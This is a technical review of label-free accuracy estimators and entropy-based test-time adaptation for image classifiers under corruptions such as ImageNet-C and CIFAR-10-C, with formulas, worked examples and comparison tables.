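Both assumptions give the same error if the two source classes are equally common and the classifier's boundary lies halfway between the two curves. Garg and colleagues also claim that the two errors differ for every classifier, but this claim comes from a sign error in their derivation. The general result doesn't depend on it.

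The corruption benchmarks fit neither assumption well. Each class is as common in ImageNet-C as in the clean images, but the images within each class look different, so this isn't label shift. Under covariate shift, accuracy is identifiable only if every kind of target image also occurs in the source data. Clean photographs include nothing like impulse noise at severity 5, so any estimator has to extrapolate to such images. This may be why ATC's estimates were off by about 30 points in the three CIFAR-10-C conditions where Meghrazi and Li could almost completely separate clean and corrupted features.

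### ATC can fail even when accuracy is identifiable

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states that average confidence and ATC both require covariate shift. It adds that ATC can still be substantially biased if the relationship between scores and errors changes. The earlier example with a reliable and a spurious feature shows how. The size of the reliable feature lay between 1 and 5 in the source data, the spurious feature had a weight of 3, and the two disagreed in 60% of the target images. These are the results for smaller maximum sizes of the reliable feature in the target data:

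| Maximum size of reliable feature | True error | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% |

The reliable feature still determines the class in every row, and every target image also occurs in the source data. Covariate shift therefore holds throughout, and weighting the source images to match the target images would give the exact error. ATC's estimate is wrong because of where its threshold lies. Among the images whose features disagree, ATC counts errors with logits between −2 and −1 as correct, and counts correct predictions with logits between 0 and 1 as errors. These two groups stay equal in size until the maximum falls below 4. After that, the low-confidence correct predictions disappear while the confident errors remain. At a maximum of 2, every disagreeing image is a confident error,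 so ATC estimates 100% accuracy when the true figure is 40%.

A corruption could have this effect if it weakened an object's shape and texture but left other cues intact. Blur, pixelation and JPEG compression could plausibly do this, because they remove fine detail but largely preserve background colours. Fog could have a similar effect by adding a texture that the network associates with one class, as may have happened with "geyser". Heavy noise is a less likely cause, since it disturbs nearly all features at once. Garg and colleagues demonstrated the failure only in a simulation, so nobody has shown which corruptions cause it in real networks.

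### Where the largest errors occurred

ATC did badly on BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet classes into broader ones so that researchers can train a network on some subclasses, such as certain breeds of dog, and test it on others. On the unfamiliar subclasses of one BREEDS task, Nonliving-26, Garg and colleagues found that ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 18.3 points with entropy and 20.1 points with confidence, both after temperature scaling. Average confidence and DoC were off by more than 29 points. ATC's error was already about 10 points on new images of the training subclasses, so unfamiliar subclasses account for only about half of it.

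On Living-17, a second BREEDS task, fitting a line to results from labelled examples of other shifts on the training subclasses cut DoC's error on unfamiliar subclasses from 24.4 points to 13.3. This was still above ATC's error of 10.2 points, which required no such fitting.

Press and colleagues compared estimators on 23 datasets using an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives estimation errors in percentage points for some of them. COT and Weighted Flips are two of the proposed repairs, explained below.

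| Target images | Average confidence | ATC | COT | Weighted Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 10.06 | 7.44 | 2.23 | 4.79 |
| ImageNet-C-bar (other corruptions) | 19.48 | 12.16 | 3.17 | 7.35 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.34 | 0.15 | 4.23 | 1.71 |
| ImageNet-D, real photographs | 10.56 | 1.35 | 27.54 | 3.18 |
| ImageNet-D, infographics | 54.12 | 36.26 | 3.44 | 3.63 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 45.12 | 20.51 | 30.38 | 21.61 |
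| Adversarially obfuscated images | 99.90 | 99.90 | 0.12 | 4.58 |
| Mean of all 23 datasets | 26.02 | 11.81 | 8.17 | 5.75 |

ATC was almost exact on sketches, which look very different from photographs, but it was 7 points off on ImageNet-C. How unusual the images look is therefore a poor guide to whether ATC will work. That 7-point error is also larger than the 2.5 to 5 points in the earlier tests. The network was about 3.6 points overconfident on clean images, so the researchers probably hadn't applied temperature scaling, but that may not fully explain the larger error.

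On obfuscated images, average confidence misestimated accuracy by 99.90 points, so the network must have been almost 100% confident and almost never right, which no threshold on confidence could reveal. This dataset also has a large effect on the averages. Without each method's worst dataset, the mean error is 7.81 points for ATC, 7.16 for COT and 5.03 for Weighted Flips, so ATC and COT are nearly level.

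### Overestimates are more common and larger

None of these comparisons gives ATC's error separately for each severity or shows whether its estimates were too high or too low.

The direction of the error is easier to work out for average confidence. DoC subtracts the same 3.6 points of overconfidence from every estimate for this network, which lowered the mean error on ImageNet-C by 3.45 points, nearly the full amount. Subtracting would have increased the error wherever average confidence was too low, so average confidence was too high in at least 74 of the 75 conditions.

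The best evidence on ATC comes from Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, who tested several estimators on a range of shifts, most of them natural changes or new subclasses. They report results separately for networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable, because that training can conceal a shift. For the other networks, ATC overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases, by 8.2 points on average. Its overall mean error was 6.6 points, which implies that the remaining estimates were about 2.7 points too low on average. At least on these shifts, then, ATC's errors were mostly overestimates, the more dangerous kind. Average confidence overestimated accuracy in 90% of cases.

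### Matching predictions to the expected class shares

Confidence optimal transport (COT) adds a fact that ATC ignores, namely how common each class is in the source data. It assigns a label to every target image so that each class is as common as in the source, and it chooses the assignment with the lowest total cost. Assigning label y to an image costs 1 − p_y, where p_y is the network's probability for that class:

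estimated error = lowest possible average of (1 − p_y) over the target images

Without the condition on class shares, COT would assign each image its most probable class, and its accuracy estimate would equal average confidence. The condition can only raise the transport cost, so the estimate never exceeds average confidence.

Suppose frogs and lorries are equally common, and a network predicts "frog" for eight of ten images and "lorry" for two, always with 90% confidence. COT has to relabel three of the "frog" predictions as "lorry". Each of these adds 0.9 to the total error and each of the other seven images adds 0.1, so the estimated error rate is 34%. Average confidence would give an estimate of only 10%, although at least three predictions must be wrong if five of the images show lorries. COT can therefore detect the bias when a corruption makes the network assign too many images to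 one class. Its tiny estimation error on the obfuscated images would make sense if the network gave nearly all of them the same few labels.

COT's accuracy estimates had the lowest error on all four corruption benchmarks in Press and colleagues' comparison, between 2.0 and 3.2 points. But COT makes large mistakes when class proportions differ between the source and target data, because it counts that difference as classification errors. This may explain its 27.5-point error on the real photographs in ImageNet-D, where ATC's estimate was almost right.

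It also needs many images. With 1,000 source and 1,000 target images, its error on ImageNet-C rose from 2.2 to 36.7 points. Two random samples of 1,000 images from 1,000 equally common classes differ enough that about 52% of the images in one have no same-class partner in the other, so even a perfect classifier would look only about 48% accurate. Larger samples reduce this problem, but Li, Zhao and colleagues note that the computation COT requires grows quadratically or cubically with sample size.

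The good results on corruptions also depend on the network. For a ViT, COT's accuracy estimate on ImageNet-C was off by 22.2 points. The ViT's underconfidence could be the cause, since the estimate can't exceed average confidence. If so, the estimate should be close wherever the ViT is rarely right, and it was off by only 1.2 points on infographics and 0.3 on quick drawings.

### Counting predictions that change during adaptation

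Press and colleagues' own method, Weighted Flips, measures how many predictions change when the network adapts to the target images through entropy minimization. The idea is that entropy minimization pulls features into tighter clusters, so if the images already cluster well, which usually goes with high accuracy, few predictions should change.

The method records the predictions on 1,000 target images, adapts the network for 1,000 steps by minimizing entropy, and classifies the same images again. Each changed prediction counts in proportion to how its original confidence ranked among the others, from 0 for the least confident to 1 for the most. A fitted curve converts the total, x, into an accuracy in percent:

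estimated accuracy = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

A total of 0 gives 76%, 100 gives 47% and 200 gives 26%. The curve never falls below about 4.5%, which accounts for nearly all of the method's 4.58-point error on the obfuscated images.

Weighted Flips had the lowest mean error over the 23 datasets, but COT did better on every corruption benchmark with the ResNet-50. Weighted Flips was more consistent, with a worst error of 21.6 points against 30.4 for COT. It also works better with few images. With 1,000 target images in total, its error on ImageNet-C was 6.5 points.

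The main drawback of Weighted Flips is that fitting its curve requires labelled data from several shifts. Press and colleagues used clean images and the four extra corruptions that the benchmark reserves for tuning, so Weighted Flips used information about corruption that ATC did not. The same curve gave an error of 8.3 points for a ViT on ImageNet-C, and refitting it on that network reduced the error to 1.6. They also fitted the curve on random subsets of their other datasets, and the method still beat COT for almost all subset sizes.

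The method works less well on small images. Its error was 9.1 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it was 16.6 points, because adaptation changed only zero to five predictions per dataset. The estimate also depends on how entropy minimization behaves. If a corruption has already moved most images deep into one class's region, adaptation may change few of those predictions, which would make the estimated accuracy too high.

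### Adding the spread of predictions over classes

Deng and colleagues combine confidence with dispersity, which measures how evenly a network's predictions spread over the classes. They put the class probabilities for n images and k classes into a table P with one row per image, and compute

score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in different directions. The score is 1 when the network is completely confident and uses all ten classes equally. If it assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence, the rows are identical and the score drops to 0.32. If every prediction gives each class 10%, the score is 0.10. Average confidence would be 1, 1 and 0.10 in these three cases, so it can't distinguish the first two.

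The nuclear norm's advantage over ATC on ImageNet-C came mostly from one network, ConvNeXt, for which the nuclear norm explained 97% of the variance in accuracy and ATC explained 41%. For the other four networks, the averages were 98.5% for the nuclear norm and 97.2% for ATC. On another benchmark, which uses scene depth to make corruptions such as fog more realistic, ATC did slightly better (98.5% against 97.5%).

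Converting the score into an accuracy estimate also requires labelled examples of other shifts. Deng and colleagues found that the score became less reliable when the rarest target class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC tracked accuracy well at every level of imbalance they tested, so adding dispersity can make an estimate worse if the class shares are unknown.

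Confident errors spread evenly over the classes also go undetected. If a network confidently labelled every frog "lorry", every lorry "ship" and so on around the list, its score would be 1 and its accuracy zero. A corruption is unlikely to cause exactly this, but test-time adaptation can come close, as it did with the objective that left CLIP with 0.9% accuracy.

### Bounds from a classifier that disagrees

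Someone deciding whether a network is safe to use may prefer a cautious lower limit on accuracy to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg's method, disagreement discrepancy (Dis²), trains a second classifier called a critic. The critic should give the same labels as the network on source images but different labels on as many target images as possible. With n_S source images and n_T target images, the method states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

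target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T) )

Suppose the network's source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 30% of target images. With 10,000 images of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 percentage points. The target error is then at most 41.4%, so accuracy is at least 58.6%.

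The bound assumes that the true labels disagree with the network no more than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg searched for critics only among linear classifiers that use the network's features or class scores. If the true labels differ from the predictions in a way that no such critic can reproduce, the bound can fail.

Mishra and Liu found that Dis² is more cautious than necessary when some target images resemble source images, because the critic then has to agree and disagree with the network on similar images. Their refinement, ODD, trains another classifier to tell source images from target images. Target images that it mistakes for source images then count for less when the critic tries to disagree. The results below are for networks without the special training that makes features indistinguishable:

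| Method | Estimates at or below true accuracy | Mean estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| ATC with entropy | 29% | 6.6 |
| Dis², using features | 100% | 28.4 |
| Dis², using class scores | 99% | 15.3 |
| ODD, using features | 99% | 25.4 |
| ODD, using class scores | 93% | 11.9 |

ODD with class scores looks like the best compromise. When its bound was wrong, accuracy was on average only 2.9 points below the bound. But 7% of its bounds were wrong, although δ = 0.01 should allow only 1%, so its assumptions evidently fail in some cases. Many of the bounds also hold only because of the last term of the formula. Without it, only 49% of ODD's bounds and 68% of those from Dis² held.

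ODD probably offers little improvement over Dis² under severe corruption. Mishra and Liu found hardly any gain when target accuracy was low, which they attribute to a lack of overlap between source and target images. When overlap is moderate, ODD can overestimate it and therefore overestimate accuracy.

### Separate thresholds for each class

MOVAL, by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, addresses networks trained on unbalanced data. These networks tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single threshold can make these errors cancel out on the source images, but they no longer cancel out if a shift changes how often the network predicts each class.

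MOVAL therefore chooses a threshold t_j for every class j, so that among the source images predicted as class j,

share scoring above t_j = share predicted correctly

Separate thresholds lowered ATC's mean error to 3.50 points, and adding a separate temperature for each class reduced it further, to 2.93. The same approach helped the other estimators much less, lowering DoC's error by 0.6 points and that of temperature-scaled confidence by 0.3.

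Class-specific calibration needs enough labelled source images of each class, although MOVAL can pool rare classes so that they share parameters. MOVAL still failed when the class proportions changed drastically. When the target images came from only the two rarest classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-10, class-specific calibration reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 points to 21.7, but 21.7 points is too large for most uses.

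Separate thresholds for each class may not help when a corruption biases predictions, as the fog example shows. If the model predicts "geyser" for about one clean ImageNet image in a thousand, 10,000 labelled images provide only about ten for fitting that class's threshold. Under fog at severity 5, the same threshold would apply to a quarter of all images. If clean "geyser" predictions are mostly right, the threshold would also be lenient, and ATC would count many of the wrong "geyser" predictions as correct.

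### Asking a second model

All of these methods rely on the outputs or features of the network under test, which the shift may have distorted. Li, Zhao and colleagues instead use CLIP as an outside reference in a method called FRAP. They choose a temperature that brings CLIP's class probabilities as close as possible to the network's on the target images, then average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. The score for an image is

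score = Σ_j (network's probability for class j × averaged probability for class j)

This is high when the network is confident and CLIP agrees. FRAP then fits a threshold on source images, as ATC does.

Over 18 target collections, FRAP's mean error was 6.53 points, only slightly better than the 6.72 for a version of COT that also uses a threshold. Replacing FRAP's outside model, CLIP, with the similar SigLIP raised its error to 7.32 points, so the choice of outside model matters more than the difference between the two methods. Corruption can also make the outside model inaccurate. In Adachi and colleagues' tests, CLIP was right on only 6% of ImageNet images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, so it could add little there.

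## When low entropy stops indicating a correct prediction

An accuracy estimate describes a whole set of images. Someone deciding whether to accept one low-entropy prediction needs a different number, the chance that this prediction is correct. It depends on the error rate e, the share a of correct predictions with entropy below the chosen threshold, and the share b of wrong predictions below it. Of all predictions, a fraction (1 − e)a are correct with low entropy and a fraction eb are wrong with low entropy, so

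chance correct = (1 − e)a / ((1 − e)a + eb)

The same relation is simpler as odds:

odds of being correct = (1 − e)/e × a/b

The first factor is the odds that a prediction is correct before its entropy is known. Low entropy multiplies those odds by a/b. If a/b is 4, a correct prediction is four times as likely as a wrong one to have low entropy.

### Three stopping points

Suppose e is the error rate, and a and b are the shares of correct and incorrect predictions that have low entropy. If a user wants, for example, 90% of low-entropy predictions to be correct, they fall short of that target when a/b is below 9e/(1 − e). They are wrong more often than right when a/b is below e/(1 − e). When a = b, a low-entropy prediction is as likely to be correct as any other, so knowing that entropy is below the threshold gives no information about correctness.

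The table shows how quickly the required ratio grows with the error rate. The second row uses the error rate of Movahhedrad and colleagues' ResNet-50 under mild brightness changes, and the last row uses its error rate under strong impulse noise.

| Error rate | Ratio needed for 90% | Ratio needed for 50% | Chance correct if a/b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 24.7% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 92% |
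| 50% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 80% | 36 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 93% | 120 | 13 | 23% |

With a constant ratio of 4, the chance that a low-entropy prediction is correct drops below 90% at an error rate of 31% and below 50% at an error rate of 80%. Entropy can rank errors well even then. Suppose 80% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones have low entropy, and all predictions on the same side of the threshold are tied. The AUROC is then 0.80 at every error rate, including 93%, where about three out of four low-entropy predictions are wrong.

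The stopping points can come in any order. In Case A, where all images at a given severity have the same entropy, a equals b from the start, yet a low-entropy prediction at the mildest severity is right 90% of the time because nearly all predictions there are right. In Case B, the AUROC is 1 at both severities, but with the cut-off that accepts the 90 lowest entropies, the accepted predictions are all correct at the mild severity and only 56% correct at the strong one, where a is 1 and b is 0.8.

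### What published results imply about the ratio

Few studies report a and b directly, but some publish enough data to calculate or bound the ratio. One is *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes EATA, a variant of Tent that adapts only on images with entropy below 0.4 ln C, or 2.76 nats for ImageNet. The paper reports how many of 50,000 images with Gaussian noise passed this threshold while a ResNet-50 adapted, and the error rate on all 50,000.

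These two numbers limit how many of the selected predictions can be right, because there can't be more correct low-entropy predictions than correct predictions:

chance correct ≤ (1 − e) / (share of images below the threshold)

At severity 3, 37,943 images passed EATA's entropy threshold. The network classified 28,500 images correctly in total, an error rate of 43.0%, so even if all of these passed, at most 75% of the selected predictions would be correct. At severity 5, 26,694 images passed and the overall error rate was 65.7%, so the limit fell to 64%. The threshold therefore could not meet a 90% target at either severity.

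Dadalto and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C give values of the ratio, though for the Gini coefficient instead of entropy. They set the cut-off to accept 95% of correct predictions, so a is 0.95 and b is the share of errors accepted.

| Images | Error | Chance correct | a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise 3, EATA | 43.0% | at most 75% | at most 2.3 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise 5, EATA | 65.7% | at most 64% | at most 3.4 |
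| CIFAR-10-C, brightness 5, DenseNet | 10% | 96.5% | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian blur 5, DenseNet | 72% | 31% | 1.1 |

A ratio of 4 is thus too optimistic for all four rows, but not for every threshold, since both cut-offs are fairly loose. A threshold that accepts nearly every prediction has a ratio close to 1 for any network, and tightening it usually raises the ratio. A stricter threshold also lowers coverage, leaving fewer predictions to use.

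The upper limit can also be estimated without labels, by counting the images below the threshold and using an accuracy estimator to obtain e. If 60% of the images have low entropy but the estimated accuracy is 30%, at least half of the low-entropy predictions must be wrong, provided the estimate is right. If the estimator overestimates accuracy, the limit will be too high.

### Why no single severity marks the point

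The error rate at a given severity differs greatly between datasets. Suppose again that a/b is 4. The WideResNet tested on CIFAR-10-C had average error rates of 25% at severity 3 and 32% at severity 4, so the chance that a low-entropy prediction is correct would drop below 90% between those two levels. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C has an average error rate of about 60% at severity 3, so the chance would already be down to 73%.

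Accuracy differs even more between corruption types. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists the accuracy of several networks on each type at severity 5. An unadapted ResNet-50 was right on 59.0% of the brightness images and 1.8% of the impulse noise images. If correct predictions were four times as likely as wrong ones to have low entropy, low-entropy predictions would be right 85% of the time for brightness and 7% for impulse noise. To reach 50% for impulse noise, correct predictions would have to be 55 times as likely as wrong ones to have low entropy.

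Which corruption is harder also depends on the network. In the same tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which normalizes each image separately rather than across a batch, was right on 40.4% of snow images and 33.6% of fog images. A ViT was right on 15.8% of snow images and 47.4% of fog images. If correct predictions were four times as likely as wrong ones to have low entropy in every case, low-entropy predictions on snow would be right 73% of the time for the ResNet and 43% for the ViT. On fog, they would be right 67% of the time for the ResNet and 78% for the ViT.

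In practice, the ratio also changes. AUROC stays nearly constant with severity on ImageNet-C but falls on CIFAR-10-C, so a constant ratio is a worse assumption for CIFAR-10-C. Even a constant AUROC doesn't guarantee a constant ratio at a fixed threshold. A corruption that raises all the entropies makes the threshold effectively stricter, which usually raises the ratio and partly offsets the higher error rate. If a corruption lowers the entropies instead, the threshold becomes effectively looser when errors are most common.

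*REALM* (2023) shows that under Gaussian noise at severity 5, many CIFAR-10 images had entropies below EATA's threshold from the start, while most ImageNet images were above it. The threshold therefore selected different shares of images on the two datasets, even though it scales with ln C.

Whether low entropy still indicates a correct prediction therefore depends on the network, the condition, the threshold and the required chance of being correct. With labelled images from the condition, one can check this directly by counting how many predictions with entropy below the threshold are correct. The formula helps when the error rate changes but a and b stay the same. This can happen when classes that the network often misclassifies become more common, provided that a and b are the same for every class. If thick fog becomes more common on a road, however, a and b have to be estimated from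 the new mixture, because they probably differ between thin and thick fog.

### Methods that learn only from low-entropy images

A wrong low-entropy prediction can do lasting damage if a network adapts on it, because the update also affects later images. EATA gives each image the weight

weight = exp(E₀ − H) if H < E₀, and 0 otherwise

where H is the image's entropy and E₀ is the threshold. An ImageNet prediction with almost zero entropy gets a weight of about 16, compared with 1 just below the threshold. The difference in actual influence is smaller, since very confident predictions push the parameters very little. EATA also skips images whose class probabilities resemble the recent average, and it penalizes changes to parameters that matter for clean images.

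In Niu and colleagues' tests, the entropy filter lowered the error on Gaussian noise from 45.3% to 43.0% at severity 3 and from 71.6% to 65.7% at severity 5, compared with adapting on every image. The best thresholds were between 0.4 and 0.5 times ln C. Stricter thresholds left too few images to learn from, and looser ones admitted images that made the network worse.

This benefit doesn't require low-entropy predictions to be mostly right. The 2023 paper offers another reason for filtering, which is that some high-entropy images produce very large updates. The method it proposes, SAR, uses the same threshold but gives every accepted image equal weight. It also looks for parameters at which entropy stays low after a small disturbance:

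minimize, over the parameters θ, the largest value of H(θ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ 0.05

The idea is that a few bad updates do less harm if small changes in the parameters hardly affect the entropy.

Niu and colleagues tested the parts of SAR separately on a ResNet-50 with group normalization. They sorted the images by class, which makes adaptation harder. Here are some of the accuracies at severity 5:

| Corruption | No adaptation | Entropy minimization | With entropy filter | With filter and disturbance |
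|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 17.9% | 3.2% | 34.5% | 33.8% |
| Fog | 33.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 49.3% |
| Zoom blur | 24.9% | 24.4% | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Glass blur | 11.3% | 8.5% | 3.1% | 18.7% |
| Average of 15 types | 30.6% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 37.0% |

The filter kept adaptation from failing on Gaussian noise, but it didn't help on fog and made results worse on both blurs. The harmful fog images may already have been deep inside another class's region, where entropy is low enough to pass the filter. The filter also removes some of the uncertain images that might have counteracted their effect.

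### Low-entropy images that mislead

The clearest case of low entropy being evidence against a prediction comes from Waterbirds, a dataset without added noise or blur that combines pictures of water birds and land birds with water or land backgrounds. In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) sorted the images by class and background and looked at the group on which the network did worst. Within that group, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the predictions suggested that the network had relied on the bird in confident correct predictions and more on the background in confident wrong ones.

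Only someone with labels could identify the worst group, and low entropy may still have been a good sign of a correct prediction across all four groups together. But adaptation can harm a group even if no one has identified it. Tent, EATA and SAR all lowered accuracy in the worst group below the unadapted network's.

Lee and colleagues explain the harm with a linear classifier that adds up features of an image. Some features, such as shape, go with the label in both the training and test images. Others, such as background, go with the label only in training. An image is harmful if minimizing its entropy brings the average scores of the two classes closer together, and they prove that this happens when

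predicted label × Σ (feature i of the image × difference in feature i between the class averages) < 0

The predicted label is +1 or −1, and the differences are those in the test images. Suppose water birds exceed land birds by 0.6 in the shape feature but fall short by 0.5 in the background feature, and the network gives both features a weight of 5. The network predicts "water bird" for two images:

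| Shape | Background | Score | Entropy | Sum in the condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.03 | +0.44 | helpful |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.03 | −0.33 | harmful |

The two predictions have exactly the same entropy, so no entropy threshold could keep the first and reject the second.

Their method, DeYO, therefore adds a test of shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and classifies the result:

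probability difference = p(predicted class, original) − p(predicted class, shuffled)

If the probability of "water bird" falls from 0.98 to 0.40, the prediction probably depended on the bird's shape. If it falls only to 0.95, the network may have relied on the water. DeYO adapts only on images whose predictions have low entropy and show a large drop in probability, and it gives extra weight to those with the lowest entropy and largest drop.

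The shape test also helps on corrupted images, though not always. *POEM* (Yi, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 44.7% accuracy with EATA and 47.8% with DeYO, which uses the shape test. With group normalization, however, DeYO's accuracy on fog was only 4.1%, far below the 34.0% without adaptation, while EATA reached 48.9%. Confident errors under fog could pass the shape test if the network's wrong answer also depended on how the fog's texture was arranged.

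Many of the images that DeYO selects are still misclassified. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared the network's predictions on those images with the true labels. On ImageNet-C, DeYO selected about 14% of the images, and about 64% of those were classified correctly. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it selected 28% of the images, and 54% of those were classified correctly. If the network's accuracy on ImageNet-C was near the 48% in Yi and colleagues' tests, the ratio a/b for DeYO's combined rule was only about 2.

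*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* treats suspected errors differently instead of just leaving them out. The method changes an image's style slightly, which shouldn't affect the prediction, and separately shuffles its patches, which should. It lowers the entropy of predictions that respond as expected and raises the entropy of those that do the opposite.

### Same entropy, different accuracy

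Yi and colleagues found that a prediction's earlier entropy, as well as its current entropy, can help indicate whether it is correct. Their method, POEM, updates the network on a batch and then classifies the same batch again. For some images, the entropy starts above the threshold and falls below it after the update. The predictions for these images were considerably more accurate than those for other images in the same entropy range.

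The ratio a/b is therefore an average over images with different chances of being classified correctly. If an image's entropy falls after the network has learned from other images, the image presumably shares useful features with them. Entropy measured at a single moment doesn't include this information.

POEM updates the network again on these images and combines the adapted network's output with that of a partly frozen copy. With the ordinary ResNet-50, it averaged 49.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, against DeYO's 47.8%. Yi and colleagues also gave the older methods the same number of updates on four corruption types, and POEM remained more accurate, so the choice of images seems to matter.

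POEM was also less sensitive to the threshold than EATA, whose accuracy dropped sharply at high thresholds. Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to EATA giving high-entropy images larger weights, but EATA's formula gives them smaller weights. A more likely cause is that raising the threshold, E₀, increases every weight. Raising it from 0.4 ln 1000 to 0.8 ln 1000 multiplies the weights of the images already accepted by 16, so the network takes much larger steps.

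### Adaptation without correct predictions

All of these filters are based on the assumption that a network needs correct predictions to learn from during adaptation. To test this, Press and colleagues split the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 into an adaptation set and a held-out set. From the adaptation set, they removed every image that the network initially classified correctly. They then ran Tent on the remaining images for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the held-out set.

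| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| Those classified correctly | 10.50 points |
| Those with the true class among the ten most probable | 7.88 points |

Tent kept 85% of its gain from adaptation even when all the predictions it started from were wrong. Entropy was still related to error across the full set. The correctly classified images made up 45% of the set and had an average entropy of 1.85 nats, against 2.84 for the whole set, which implies an average of about 3.65 for the misclassified ones. But Tent's gain depended little on this relationship. Tent also did almost as well without many of the images that had low initial entropy.

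Press and colleagues explain this by how image features cluster. At first the tightening clusters stay near those of the training images, but after many more steps they drift away. Improvements in clustering correlated with the initial gains in accuracy (0.70), and the drift correlated with changes in accuracy while it was falling (−0.79).

Wrong predictions can plausibly help in this way when there are a thousand classes. A noisy image of a terrier that the network labels as another breed can still help the network learn to separate dogs from noise. The gain was smaller after removing images whose true class was in the top ten, which fits this explanation because those images are the near misses. With two classes, there are no near misses of this kind. In the earlier example with a single adjustable constant, training on misclassified images alone would push the constant further in the wrong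 direction.

The experiment also covers only one corruption type, at moderate severity, and the network's predictions were all wrong only at the start. As the network improved, it may have begun to classify some of the remaining images correctly and learned from those. The experiment doesn't contradict EATA's results in the same condition, where adapting on the lowest-entropy images worked better than adapting on the highest-entropy ones. Images with intermediate entropy may be enough for adaptation even if those with the highest entropy do harm.

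A large share of Tent's gain comes from renormalizing, which is one reason not to treat its success as evidence that low-entropy predictions were correct. This result is another. Adaptation might therefore still work in conditions where low-entropy predictions are unreliable.

### Gains and harms over 75 conditions

The CIFAR-10-C study that Guha Majumdar and Saha published in August 2026 shows where entropy minimization helped. Tent raised their WideResNet's accuracy by 4.0 points at severity 1 and 24.9 points at severity 5. Most of this came from renormalizing, but the entropy step also contributed more as severity rose:

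| Severity | Gain from renormalizing | Accuracy after renormalizing | Further gain from entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | 90.37% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6.99 | 88.33% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 11.58 | 86.50% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 15.74 | 83.38% | 1.41 |
| 5 | 23.07 | 79.56% | 1.86 |

On impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition, renormalizing raised accuracy from 27.1% to 63.7% and entropy minimization added another 3.2 points.

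The entropy step acts on the renormalized network, which still classifies four in five images correctly at severity 5. Most of the predictions the step reinforces are therefore correct, even though low entropy should be least trustworthy at high severity. The step also has more errors to correct there than at severity 1.

Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The unadapted network was at least 90% accurate in all six. The drops were small. On brightness at severity 1, accuracy fell by 1.14 points, and renormalizing alone accounted for 0.79 of those points. On fog at severity 2, renormalizing alone lowered accuracy below that of the unadapted network, but Tent did not.

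Guha Majumdar and Saha also found that EATA behaved almost exactly like renormalizing alone, with an average difference of 0.09 points. They suggest that its reliability filter had blocked most of the adaptation. Judging by their settings, the cause was probably EATA's other filter, which skips predictions that resemble the recent average. They skipped images with a cosine similarity above 0.05, the original value for ImageNet, whereas the original value for CIFAR-10 is 0.4. If the average is spread evenly over C classes, every prediction has a similarity to it of at least 1/√C, which is 0.03 for a thousand classes but 0.32 for ten. The filter would therefore have rejected nearly every image after the first batch, whatever its entropy. In the original tests on CIFAR-10-C, EATA used about 82% of the images and had a slightly lower error than Tent (19.7% against 20.2%).

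Gains do not always grow with severity. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a mixture of all 15 corruption types from ImageNet-C. A ViT's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.2% at severity 3 but fell from 29.9% to 16.5% at severity 5. SAR's safeguards made little difference at severity 3, where it reached 70.7%, but a large one at severity 5, where it reached 57.1%. The CIFAR-10-C study did not record the entropies of individual images, so it can't show how the link between low entropy and correct predictions changed across its 75 conditions.

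### Why entropy is a poorer signal after minimization

Entropy minimization lowers the entropies of wrong predictions as well as correct ones. The fractions of correct and wrong predictions that fall below a fixed entropy threshold both move towards 1, so the chance that a low-entropy prediction is correct approaches the network's overall accuracy.

Low-entropy predictions can become less accurate even when adaptation lowers the overall error rate. Suppose that before adaptation the error rate is 50%, and 80% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones have low entropy. A low-entropy prediction is then right 80% of the time. If adaptation cuts the error rate to 40%, but 98% of correct predictions and 70% of wrong ones now have low entropy, a low-entropy prediction is right only 68% of the time.

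If minimization had kept the images in the same order by entropy, a lower threshold could solve this by restoring the shares of 80% and 20%, which would raise the chance to 86%. But finding that threshold requires labelled images processed by the adapted network, and the network may keep changing. The order can also get worse, especially if adaptation pulls uncertain images into the wrong cluster.

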